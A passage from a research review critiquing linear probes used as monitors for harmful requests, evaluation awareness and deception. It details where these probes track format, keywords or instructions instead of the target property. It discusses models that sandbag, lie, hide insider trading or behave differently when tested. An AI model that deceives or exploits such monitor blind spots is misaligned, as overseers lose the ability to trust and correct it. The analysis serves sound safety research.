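The results of both studies may be due to the training contrast rather than the models, because intent, vocabulary and style all predict the label when a probe has to separate HarmBench from Alpaca. This problem is common in public data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) counts 17 datasets in its benchmark of malicious and benign prompts, after merging two overlapping sources. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so the source alone determines the label in 11 of the 17.

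If the reply is right, a probe should do better when it is trained on safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, which has such prompts, using four base models. Base models are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation of the last eight tokens.

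Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with one or two kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts. He trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. For example, a probe tested on prompts containing words with two meanings, such as "kill", was trained only on other kinds of prompt, such as questions about historical events or video games. He also trained classifiers that saw only the text, and the best of these used short sequences of characters.

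For a second test, he took the probes trained on XSTest and ran them on OR-Bench, which other researchers had built in a different way. It has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The AUROCs, and the share of the alarming but safe OR-Bench prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, were:

| | XSTest | OR-Bench | Safe OR-Bench prompts flagged |
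|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not given |

The XSTest column supports the reply. The probes beat the text-only classifier in all eight groups on all four models, so the activations make available information that goes well beyond spelling and vocabulary. This information can't come from refusal training, because these are base models. The probes' AUROC also stayed about the same when Tsatsos applied them, unchanged, to the chat versions of these models.

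The OR-Bench results provide much weaker support. The probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty ranges overlap. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but about a third of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of these false alarms could be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels, which come from a moderation process rather than an independent check of what is harmful.

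His results also show that a fixed threshold can easily make a probe seem to fail on a new dataset. He set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, but the probes' AUROCs there were between 0.67 and 0.84, so they had learned something transferable.

More varied training data may help too. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on 13 benchmarks, holding out each one in turn. With HarmBench held out, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished HarmBench prompts from a shared pool of harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.81. That is far better than Wang and colleagues' detection rates of 29.0% and 7.5% for the chat version of this model might suggest. But the two studies used different training data and different measures, so it's hard to say how much of the gap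 comes from each.

David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. The AUROC on HarmBench rose to about 0.91. Over nine datasets, the average gain for Llama was 3.8 points when the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and 3.6 points when it named them "A" and "B" without explaining the letters. So the gain didn't depend on mentioning malice. They explicitly don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness.

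There is also some evidence that shortcuts don't explain every failure. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC when whole datasets were held out. Fomin looked for features that revealed which dataset a prompt came from and found that they did not causally explain the drop. Harmful requests differ between datasets, so a probe may do worse on a new one partly because it has never seen that kind of harm.

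### Harmful requests and sensitive topics

A topic can mislead a probe just as a word can. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes meant to detect help with biological and chemical weapons while a model is writing its answer. Such probes often raise false alarms when biologists discuss their work. Although the title refers to intent, the probes are trained to predict whether an exchange, including the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, contains harmful content.

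Two of their test sets show how much topic matters. The first combines about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous biological information with about 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats. A probe could do well on this set just by detecting biology. The second, Bio-Conv, contains only conversations about biology, some of which violate the policy on dangerous content.

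He and colleagues scored the probes with a variant of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Random scores would get about 2% on this measure, compared with 50% on ordinary AUROC. On Llama 3.1 8B, their probe got 96.0% on the first set, close to the 93.4% for a competing design that takes the highest-scoring stretch of text. On Bio-Conv, where the harmless conversations are also about biology, their probe got 68.3% and the competing design got 19.6%.

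He and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how probes combine the scores of individual tokens. An existing design averages the scores in each window of 16 consecutive tokens and gives the highest windows most of the weight. They instead average the eight highest window scores. During training, they also penalize scores that vary a lot within a harmless exchange. With the same training data, these changes raised the average over the two biology sets from 65.4% to 82.2% on Llama. The training contrast is therefore only one of the things that make a probe sensitive to keywords.

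They say the rule improves results because a harmful verdict now needs support from several parts of the text. This is doubtful, because the windows overlap. Suppose one word scores 32 and every other token scores 0. The word falls inside 16 different windows, each with an average of 2, so the average of the eight highest windows is also 2. A single word can therefore still produce the whole score. The improvement may come more from what the probe learns in training than from the rule itself.

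To test the effect of keywords directly, He and colleagues combined 64 terms related to biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. A language model wrote a prompt for each pair, a second model rated how suspicious each prompt sounded, and the researchers kept the 448 with the lowest rating. Every probe and a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier had a lower AUROC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests. The new probe still beat the older design, by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. Most probes also flagged users who wanted advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease.

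Two other results show that the probes don't depend on memorised English words. A probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.999 on English conversations and 0.997 on conversations in other languages. He and colleagues also tested text written in five letter codes. While the model couldn't read a code, the probe's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64. After they trained the model to read it, the same probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 without retraining, so it must have been using content the model decoded. But a probe that recognised biological weapons as a topic would pass both tests. The language test in particular used the first set, whose harmless conversations are mostly about other topics.

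### A useful filter and a valid measure of intent

A probe can be a useful filter even if it is not a valid measure of intent. A useful filter catches enough dangerous traffic at an acceptable cost and without too many false alarms. For a probe to be a valid measure of intent, its score has to follow intent when wording and topic change. Developers have mostly tested whether probes are useful filters.

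Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, describes classifiers trained on synthetic data generated from written categories of harmful and permissible content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers built from language models.

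Combining the probe with a separate classifier also helped, because their errors overlapped less than those of two such classifiers. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks, a probe misses 20%, and the system stops anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the probe misses everything the classifier misses, 10% do, the same as with the classifier alone. A probe can therefore improve the system by making different errors from the classifier, whether or not it detects intent.

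A probe that accurately measures intent could even be a worse filter. A company may decide that its model should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whoever is asking. The model should then refuse both a curious student and a poisoner, but a probe that correctly distinguished them would let the student through. The company needs a probe that detects the content of the request instead. The high-stakes probe mentioned earlier is meant to detect something different from both intent and content. According to David and Fomin, that approach caught 43% of its targets at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with about 55% for the best monitor built from a language model.

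Sometimes the label doesn't even mark harmful content. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* concerns attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The attacks hide instructions in what the agent sees. A linear probe separated clean screens from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But the label recorded only whether the screen had a visible overlay that could carry an attack.

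How well a probe must detect intent depends on what the developer does when it flags a message. If the message only goes to a larger classifier, a false alarm uses a little extra computation. If the company closes the account because it takes the score as evidence that the user meant harm, the probe has to distinguish malicious users from novelists, biologists and people playing the game Plague Inc. OR-Bench tests a similar distinction on prompts from a source outside the probes' training data. Given pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt from it, the probes that Tsatsos trained scored the harmless prompt as more harmful in between a sixth and a third of cases.

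## Do probes for evaluation awareness detect a test or the format of a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Developers use safety tests to help decide whether to release a model, but a model that recognises a test could behave better than it does in ordinary use or deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous skill. Asking the model whether a prompt looks like a test is an awkward way to measure this ability because the question itself mentions testing. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't require asking the model a question.

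The data have the same weakness as data on harmful requests. Test prompts mostly come from benchmarks, with lettered options or tidy word problems, while deployment prompts (those from ordinary use) mostly come from chat logs. A probe could separate the two by format alone.

### Probes built from answers about testing

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built their main probe for Llama 3.3 70B from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No", without using either kind of prompt. They attached each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer letter. The probe direction is the mean activation for answers that affirm a test minus the mean for answers that deny one. Each letter was the affirming answer half the time, so the letter couldn't predict the label. But in the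 example above, affirming a test also means saying "yes", so the direction may partly represent agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each new prompt by averaging the dot product of this direction with the activation at every token. They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as testing and half as deployment. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and wasn't just exploiting spurious correlations.

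The baselines are too weak for that conclusion. The SAD test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so the two differ in much more than length and punctuation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same 400 prompts, and it reached 0.993 on held-out ones. Vocabulary therefore almost completely reveals the label. The comparison doesn't show that text predicts the label better than activations do, because the classifier was trained on labelled SAD prompts and the probe wasn't. The random directions were also at a disadvantage, because Nguyen and colleagues used SAD itself to choose the best of 80 layers for the real probe, then tried the random directions only at that layer.

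The probe's mistakes suggest that it responds to format. It flagged real user queries that resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the two non-repeating elements in an array. Nguyen and colleagues also ran it on four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception. It flagged between 37% and 100% of each set, which they took to suggest that models may already recognise many safety tests. But they also noticed that flagged prompts often contained more structured or formatted text, and a probe that detected only structure could produce the same percentages.

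### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a crossed design, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests that the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| **Free-form** | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues | ShareGPT requests |

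ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests, after matching the lengths of these two sets. She then trained a "paired" probe on all four cells. The percentages of prompts that each probe called evaluation were:

| | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT requests | Rewritten ShareGPT requests |
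|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | evaluation | evaluation | deployment | deployment |
| Standard probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired probe | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Putting ShareGPT requests into benchmark format raised the standard probe's rate from 0% to 94.5%. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without that format left the rate at about 0%. The standard probe therefore responds to the prompt's structure, not its formal tone. Results were similar at the other layers tested.

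It is less clear that the probe was wrong. A request rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test item, and nothing in its text shows that it began as a real request. A single line of dialogue gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova labelled prompts by where they came from, but a model sees only the text. The experiment shows that the standard probe follows format, but not whether the model can tell tests from real use better than the probe does, because the text of these prompts barely indicates which they are.

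The paired probe's success is suspicious for the same reason. Devbunova writes that it "successfully learns the underlying concept", but every cell has its own source or rewriting step, and the test prompts come from the same four cells as the training prompts. As in the earlier example with four datasets, a probe can score well by learning which clusters belong on which side. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's training data, and DeepSeek's rewriting may leave a recognisable style. The probe could use either cue. It scores 100% on lines that hardly suggest a test, which is easier to explain if it is detecting MuTual.

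Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and both classified all of them as deployment. She concludes that such probes are not general safety monitors. But AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks, so if origin decides the label, the paired probe misclassified all 920 prompts from these new sources. The error is understandable because a bare harmful request could easily come from a real user. A more informative experiment would test transfer between formats, using several sources in each cell and prompts whose text gives real evidence of context.

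Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had language models classify Devbunova's prompts directly. Across 32 runs, the best AUROC was 0.622. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts. It classified over 90% of the real benchmark questions as evaluation but got almost none of the rewritten requests right, much like the standard probe.

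They also used Nguyen and colleagues' method to build probes for ten Gemma models and tested the probes on the same prompts. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, but between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers, so much of the apparent success may come from choosing the layer after seeing the results.

### Rewrites that leave the prompt intact

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal representation of evaluation that doesn't depend on format. They trained a logistic regression probe for Gemma 2 9B on SAD prompts and tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. The alterations reduced the model's own accuracy at distinguishing tests from deployment, which fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC never fell below 0.98.

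The alterations are a poor test of this claim because they leave the original prompt in place. One adds an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The other two add, before the prompt, a statement that the assistant is being tested. Test and deployment prompts get the same addition, so the vocabulary that separates the two classes is still there. If the added text shifts every activation by the same vector **c**, every prompt's score **w** · **x** changes by the same amount, **w** · **c**, and the AUROC stays the same, even if the probe detects only multiple-choice questions.

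Nayan and colleagues also had a version of the prompts paraphrased by a language model. That version would be a better test, but their detailed results for this probe don't include it. They report that a difference-of-means probe stayed near chance, and say this rules out leakage of test items into the training data. The near-chance result doesn't rule out surface features, because logistic regression can use a surface feature that difference of means fails to isolate.

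### The same tasks in 36 pairs of framings

Even if a probe does respond to evaluation, its direction depends on the prompts used to build it. To measure how much, Noël wrote six texts that present a task as a test, for example as a trial that an oversight team is monitoring, and six that present it as ordinary use, making 36 pairs of framings. He put identical tasks inside all the framings, so only the framings varied, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each pair.

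He then scored every direction on SAD. Like several earlier studies, he used the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs, all with the same evaluation framing:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
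| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the correlation uses their logarithm. A researcher using the first framing would report that awareness grows with model size, while one using the third would report that it shrinks. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

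With only four models, a correlation can easily be large by chance. Noël answers that the slopes are repeatable, with a correlation of 0.78 between those computed on separate halves of SAD. This shows that the choice of test prompts isn't causing the differences, but a repeatable quirk in one of the four models could still produce a large correlation. Noël later repeated the study on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Both positive and negative correlations appeared again, but 67% of the pairs gave a positive correlation for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2, so the framings are not evenly split in every family.

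Noël also compared the directions across ten models from four families. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions built from the same pair of framings, but on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged 0.37.

The first number is less impressive than it looks because every task has the same text around it. Even a direction computed from a single task has a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction computed from all tasks. The second number includes pairs that share one of their two framings. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all pairs, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These figures imply an average cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that share neither framing.

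That is still well above zero, the average for random directions, so the framings have something in common in the activations. It could be a representation of being tested, or another property shared by Noël's six evaluation texts. Using many framings would help isolate it. If the three parts are independent, averaging all 36 directions would raise the common share from 27% to about 70%, because the parts specific to each framing would partly cancel out.

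Directions built from contrasting prompts also transferred badly in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model organism is a model that researchers give a behaviour so that they can study it. The probes were used to predict whether this model would produce a special marker. Four such directions had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 over four benchmarks. One reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but all four ranked prompts from WildChat, the collection of everyday conversations, worse than chance.

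### How much of the score depends on the model

Studies of evaluation awareness report one score per model and treat it as a fact about the model. Noël tested this assumption with generalizability theory, a method from psychology for estimating how much of a measurement comes from the thing measured and how much from the way it is measured.

Here is a small example with invented AUROCs for two models and two pairs of framings:

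| | Framings 1 | Framings 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Large model | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.76** | **0.755** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each model's average. This gives the model effects, −0.005 and +0.005.
2. Do the same for the framings. This also gives −0.005 and +0.005.
3. Predict each score by adding the two effects to the overall average, and see what is left over. For the small model with framings 1, the prediction is 0.755 − 0.005 − 0.005 = 0.745. The real score is 0.70, which leaves −0.045. The other three scores also leave 0.045, with a plus or a minus sign.

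The leftover is called the interaction. Squaring the effects gives 0.000025 for models, 0.000025 for framings and 0.002025 for the interaction, so the model accounts for 1.2% of the variance and the interaction for 97.6%. Which model scores higher depends on the framing.

Noël's full analysis adds the test prompts as a third factor and corrects for chance variation. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The ranking of the models also changed greatly from one pair of framings to another. Agreement across the 36 pairs was 0.066 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

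The variances also show how reliable a comparison of models would be with more data:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + P/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the interaction between models and framings, P is the interaction between models and test prompts, and R is the remainder. The study uses k pairs of framings and n blocks of test prompts. The formula leaves out any framing effect that raises every model's score equally, because such an effect doesn't change the comparison between models.

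With one pair of framings and one block of prompts, the reliability was 0.018, far below the conventional target of 0.80. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the framing term, F/k, would stay the same. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a study would need about nine pairs of framings to reach 0.80 if the real differences between models are as large as the differences in published scores.

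Even a good instrument can have low reliability when the models it ranks barely differ, and these four may be about equally aware of tests. The figures also vary between families, with the model's share at 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, where reliability reached 0.263. Noël acknowledges that the Qwen2.5 estimates rest on only four models, and that the size of the framing effect depends on the framings he wrote.

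Small processing choices also matter. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component.

Unreliable scores also affect Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things. They compared six measures of it across their models and found that only one of the 15 correlations was significant. But unreliable measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, because their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a probe score had a reliability of 0.018, its expected correlation with a perfect measure of the same trait would be at most about 0.13. Nayan and colleagues studied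 a much wider range of models, so their probe scores are probably more reliable than that, but they would need to measure the reliability before drawing this conclusion.

### Directions with no consistent evaluation content

A score that takes the best layer and ignores which class ranks higher will be above zero even for a meaningless direction, so researchers need to know what such a direction would score. To find out, Noël randomised the labels used to build the direction. Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't apply directly here, because these probes are tested on prompts they weren't trained on.

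For question i, let **a**ᵢ be the activation at the answer that affirms a test and **b**ᵢ the activation at the answer that denies one. The real direction is the average of **a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ. The control is

**d** = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ)

where n is the number of questions and each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The control uses the same model, questions and layers, but its direction no longer consistently points from "no test" to "test".

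Noël applied this control to four Qwen2.5 scores from Manek (2026), *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Manek's released code contains two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. The average control score was between 70% and 116% of the published score. One model beat its control by at least two standard deviations with one format, and two different models did with the other. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.203 and 0.220 with the two formats.

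Meaningless directions score so well because the two halves of SAD differ in many ways. In Noël's models, a random direction had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, ignoring which class ranked higher. Choosing the best of many layers raises the score further. Noël cautions that the result isn't evidence that the models lack a representation of being tested. A real signal could exist but be hard to detect on a dataset whose classes differ this much in form.

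These controls make other published scores harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six models and concludes that all six internally distinguish evaluation from deployment. Noël's controls for the 7B model correspond to AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. The studies used different models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 0.7 at the best layer is not convincing without a similar control. Nguyen and colleagues' 0.816 is well above Noël's control values and might hold up, but Noël didn't run the controls on their 70B model.

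### Two claims about model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claim in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that awareness increases with model size according to a power law. They tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They left out the Qwen family because its scores followed an unusual pattern, which they connected to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek included Qwen and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and in Qwen2.5 it rose and fell irregularly.

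Noël attributes the disagreement to the choice of framings, since his own pairs produce correlations of both signs. His results show that framings can cause such a disagreement, but probably not that they caused this one, because Chaudhary and colleagues used the 203 questions from Nguyen and colleagues, and Manek's set of 203 pairs appears to be the same. But the two studies used different models, sharing only the Gemma and Llama families in different generations, and Noël notes that this makes their slopes hard to compare.

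Noël also corrected Chaudhary and colleagues' scores for the advantage of choosing the best layer. The correlation with size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, so he counts the claim as surviving the correction. But he couldn't run the randomised-label control on their models. Their result also comes from a single set of contrasting prompts, which by his own argument is not enough to compare models.

Manek also claims that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones, and suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. Noël found that the AUROC is nearly the same at many layers, so a small change in the data can move the best layer a long way. When he resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%.

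The earliest peak Manek reports is for the 14B Qwen2.5 model, at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of 48 layers. By Manek's description, the activations come from before each layer's attention step, so at the first layer they are just the input embeddings of individual tokens. The probe direction there can depend only on the embeddings of the answer letters, A and B, and a prompt's score can depend only on which tokens it contains. The AUROC at this layer was 0.754, even though the activations did not yet combine information from different tokens.

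## Do probes for deception detect deception?

Probes for harmful requests and for evaluation awareness look for a property of the prompt. A deception probe is supposed to detect something about the model's own answer, and a deceptive answer can look exactly like an honest one. The label "deceptive" can mean at least four things:

- **A false statement.** What the model writes is untrue.
- **A statement the model represents as false.** The model's activations mark the statement as untrue, but the model writes it anyway.
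- **An instruction to lie.** The prompt tells the model to deceive someone.
- **An intention to mislead.** The model writes the answer in order to give someone a false belief.

All four usually occur together in training data, because the easiest way to collect lies is to tell a model to lie about facts it knows. Other situations separate them:

| Situation | False | Represented as false | Instruction to lie | Intention to mislead |
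|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, the model names the wrong capital | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The model repeats a myth that it learned as fact | yes | no | no | no |
| Told to lie, the model names the right capital anyway | no | no | yes | unclear |
| In a game, the model plays a character who thinks the Earth is flat | yes | yes | no | no |
| The model reports only the tests that a faulty program passed | no | no | no | yes |

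The last row is deception by omission, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies it separately from fabrication.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early probes in this area targeted the truth of statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell (2023) with showing that a small neural network could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The network outperformed methods that used only the model's output. Their paper is titled *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but a classifier of true and false statements covers at most the first two meanings of "deceptive".

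Levinstein and Herrmann replied with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which found that truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Ambiguous training data could explain this failure. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Italy" (false) could learn either whether the statement is true or whether the city and the country belong together. These properties agree on every affirmative sentence but disagree on every negated one, since "Paris is not in Italy" is true although Paris and Italy don't belong together. Belonging together is the XOR of truth and negation, so this is a natural case of the problem that XOR features cause for probes trained in a single format.

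*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues (2024) fixed truth probes trained only on affirmative statements. They found that the direction such a probe learns mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on negation, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. The model had represented truth in both kinds of sentence, but affirmative statements alone weren't enough to isolate it.

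### From instructions to realistic scenarios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, moved from statements to a model's behaviour. They built two training sets for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, each true scientific fact appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases. In the second, the model plays characters who have a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

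Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a safety test). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still did not consider current probes a robust defence.

These results are impressive because the test scenarios differ so much from lists of scientific facts. But the 1% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary chat. A probe that responded to any tense scenario with a motive to lie would also rarely flag ordinary chat. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the probe would flag a model that stays honest under pressure.

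*AgentDecept* (2026), which tested probes on AI agents that use tools, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a 1% rate.

### The instruction or the lie?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' first training set is labeled by instruction, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction and ignore the answer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested a similar probe on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar asked each model 1,000 factual questions twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to answer falsely. The probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

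However, in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction. Kumar calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed lies:

| Model | Successful lies | Failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime" and can't distinguish successful from failed deception. The first claim is well supported, because correct answers given after an instruction to lie scored above nearly all the honest ones. The second doesn't follow. If honest answers scored 0, failed lies 5 and successful lies 10, both columns would show an AUROC of 1, yet the probe would separate successful from failed lies perfectly. Kumar would need to compare successful and failed lies directly.

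He also suggests that the probe may detect an intention to deceive, which the model could form and then fail to carry out. The data can't show whether the probe detects this intention or the instruction, because every example with the supposed intention also has the instruction in its prompt.

Jayabahu gives a formula for how well the label "told to lie" matches the label "lied":

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

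If a model is told to be honest half the time and to deceive the other half, and it lies 0% of the time when told to be honest and 65% of the time when told to deceive, then the instruction matches whether the model lied on 82.5% of answers. A probe that detects only the instruction would therefore look like a fairly good lie detector.

To test this possibility, Jayabahu inserted responses that made no claim about the fact in question, so they could not be lies. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received. He also held out one wording of the instruction at a time and checked whether instruction-trained probes predicted actual lies. Only two of the five wordings produced enough successful and failed lies for a comparison. The AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other.

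### When a truth probe learns the expected answer

A developer could train a truth probe on honest conversations, without instructing the model to lie, and then watch for answers that contradict the probe. Jayabahu shows that this approach also has a problem. In his game, the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time.

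In conversations with the ally, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained on these conversations therefore gets identical labels for both, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". When he tested the probe on conversations with the rival, where the two values are opposites, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006 for the true value. The same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for, so the result doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

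A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value with an AUROC of 1.000. It had twice as many training examples as the first probe, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The secret value was written in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe on a version of Gemma told to lie in this game stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, that model lied in only some of its conversations with the rival, so the test only partly replicates the original result.

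### Text that gives deception away

A model that plans to deceive may write the plan down, for example by deciding in its reasoning to fail a test on purpose (sandbagging). *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

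The study also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. The study concludes that linear probes may be brittle when detecting patterns below the surface of the text.

Whether a probe should use such text depends on what its score is for. A monitor should flag a written plan to sandbag, because the plan is evidence of sandbagging. But a program that reads the text could also find it, and researchers study activations mainly because the text may not reveal a deceptive plan. A system prompt instruction to underperform is weaker evidence, because it shows only what someone asked the model to do. A model that deceives on its own initiative may have received no such instruction.

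A comparison between a probe and a text classifier is fair only if both have access to the same text. Kumar reports that a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.56 on the smallest model and 0.48 on the largest, far below the probes. He takes the widening gap to mean that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from surface text. But the two conditions differed in their system prompts, which would have revealed the label. The classifier almost certainly didn't have access to these prompts, while the activations used by the probes could carry information from them to the end of the answer.

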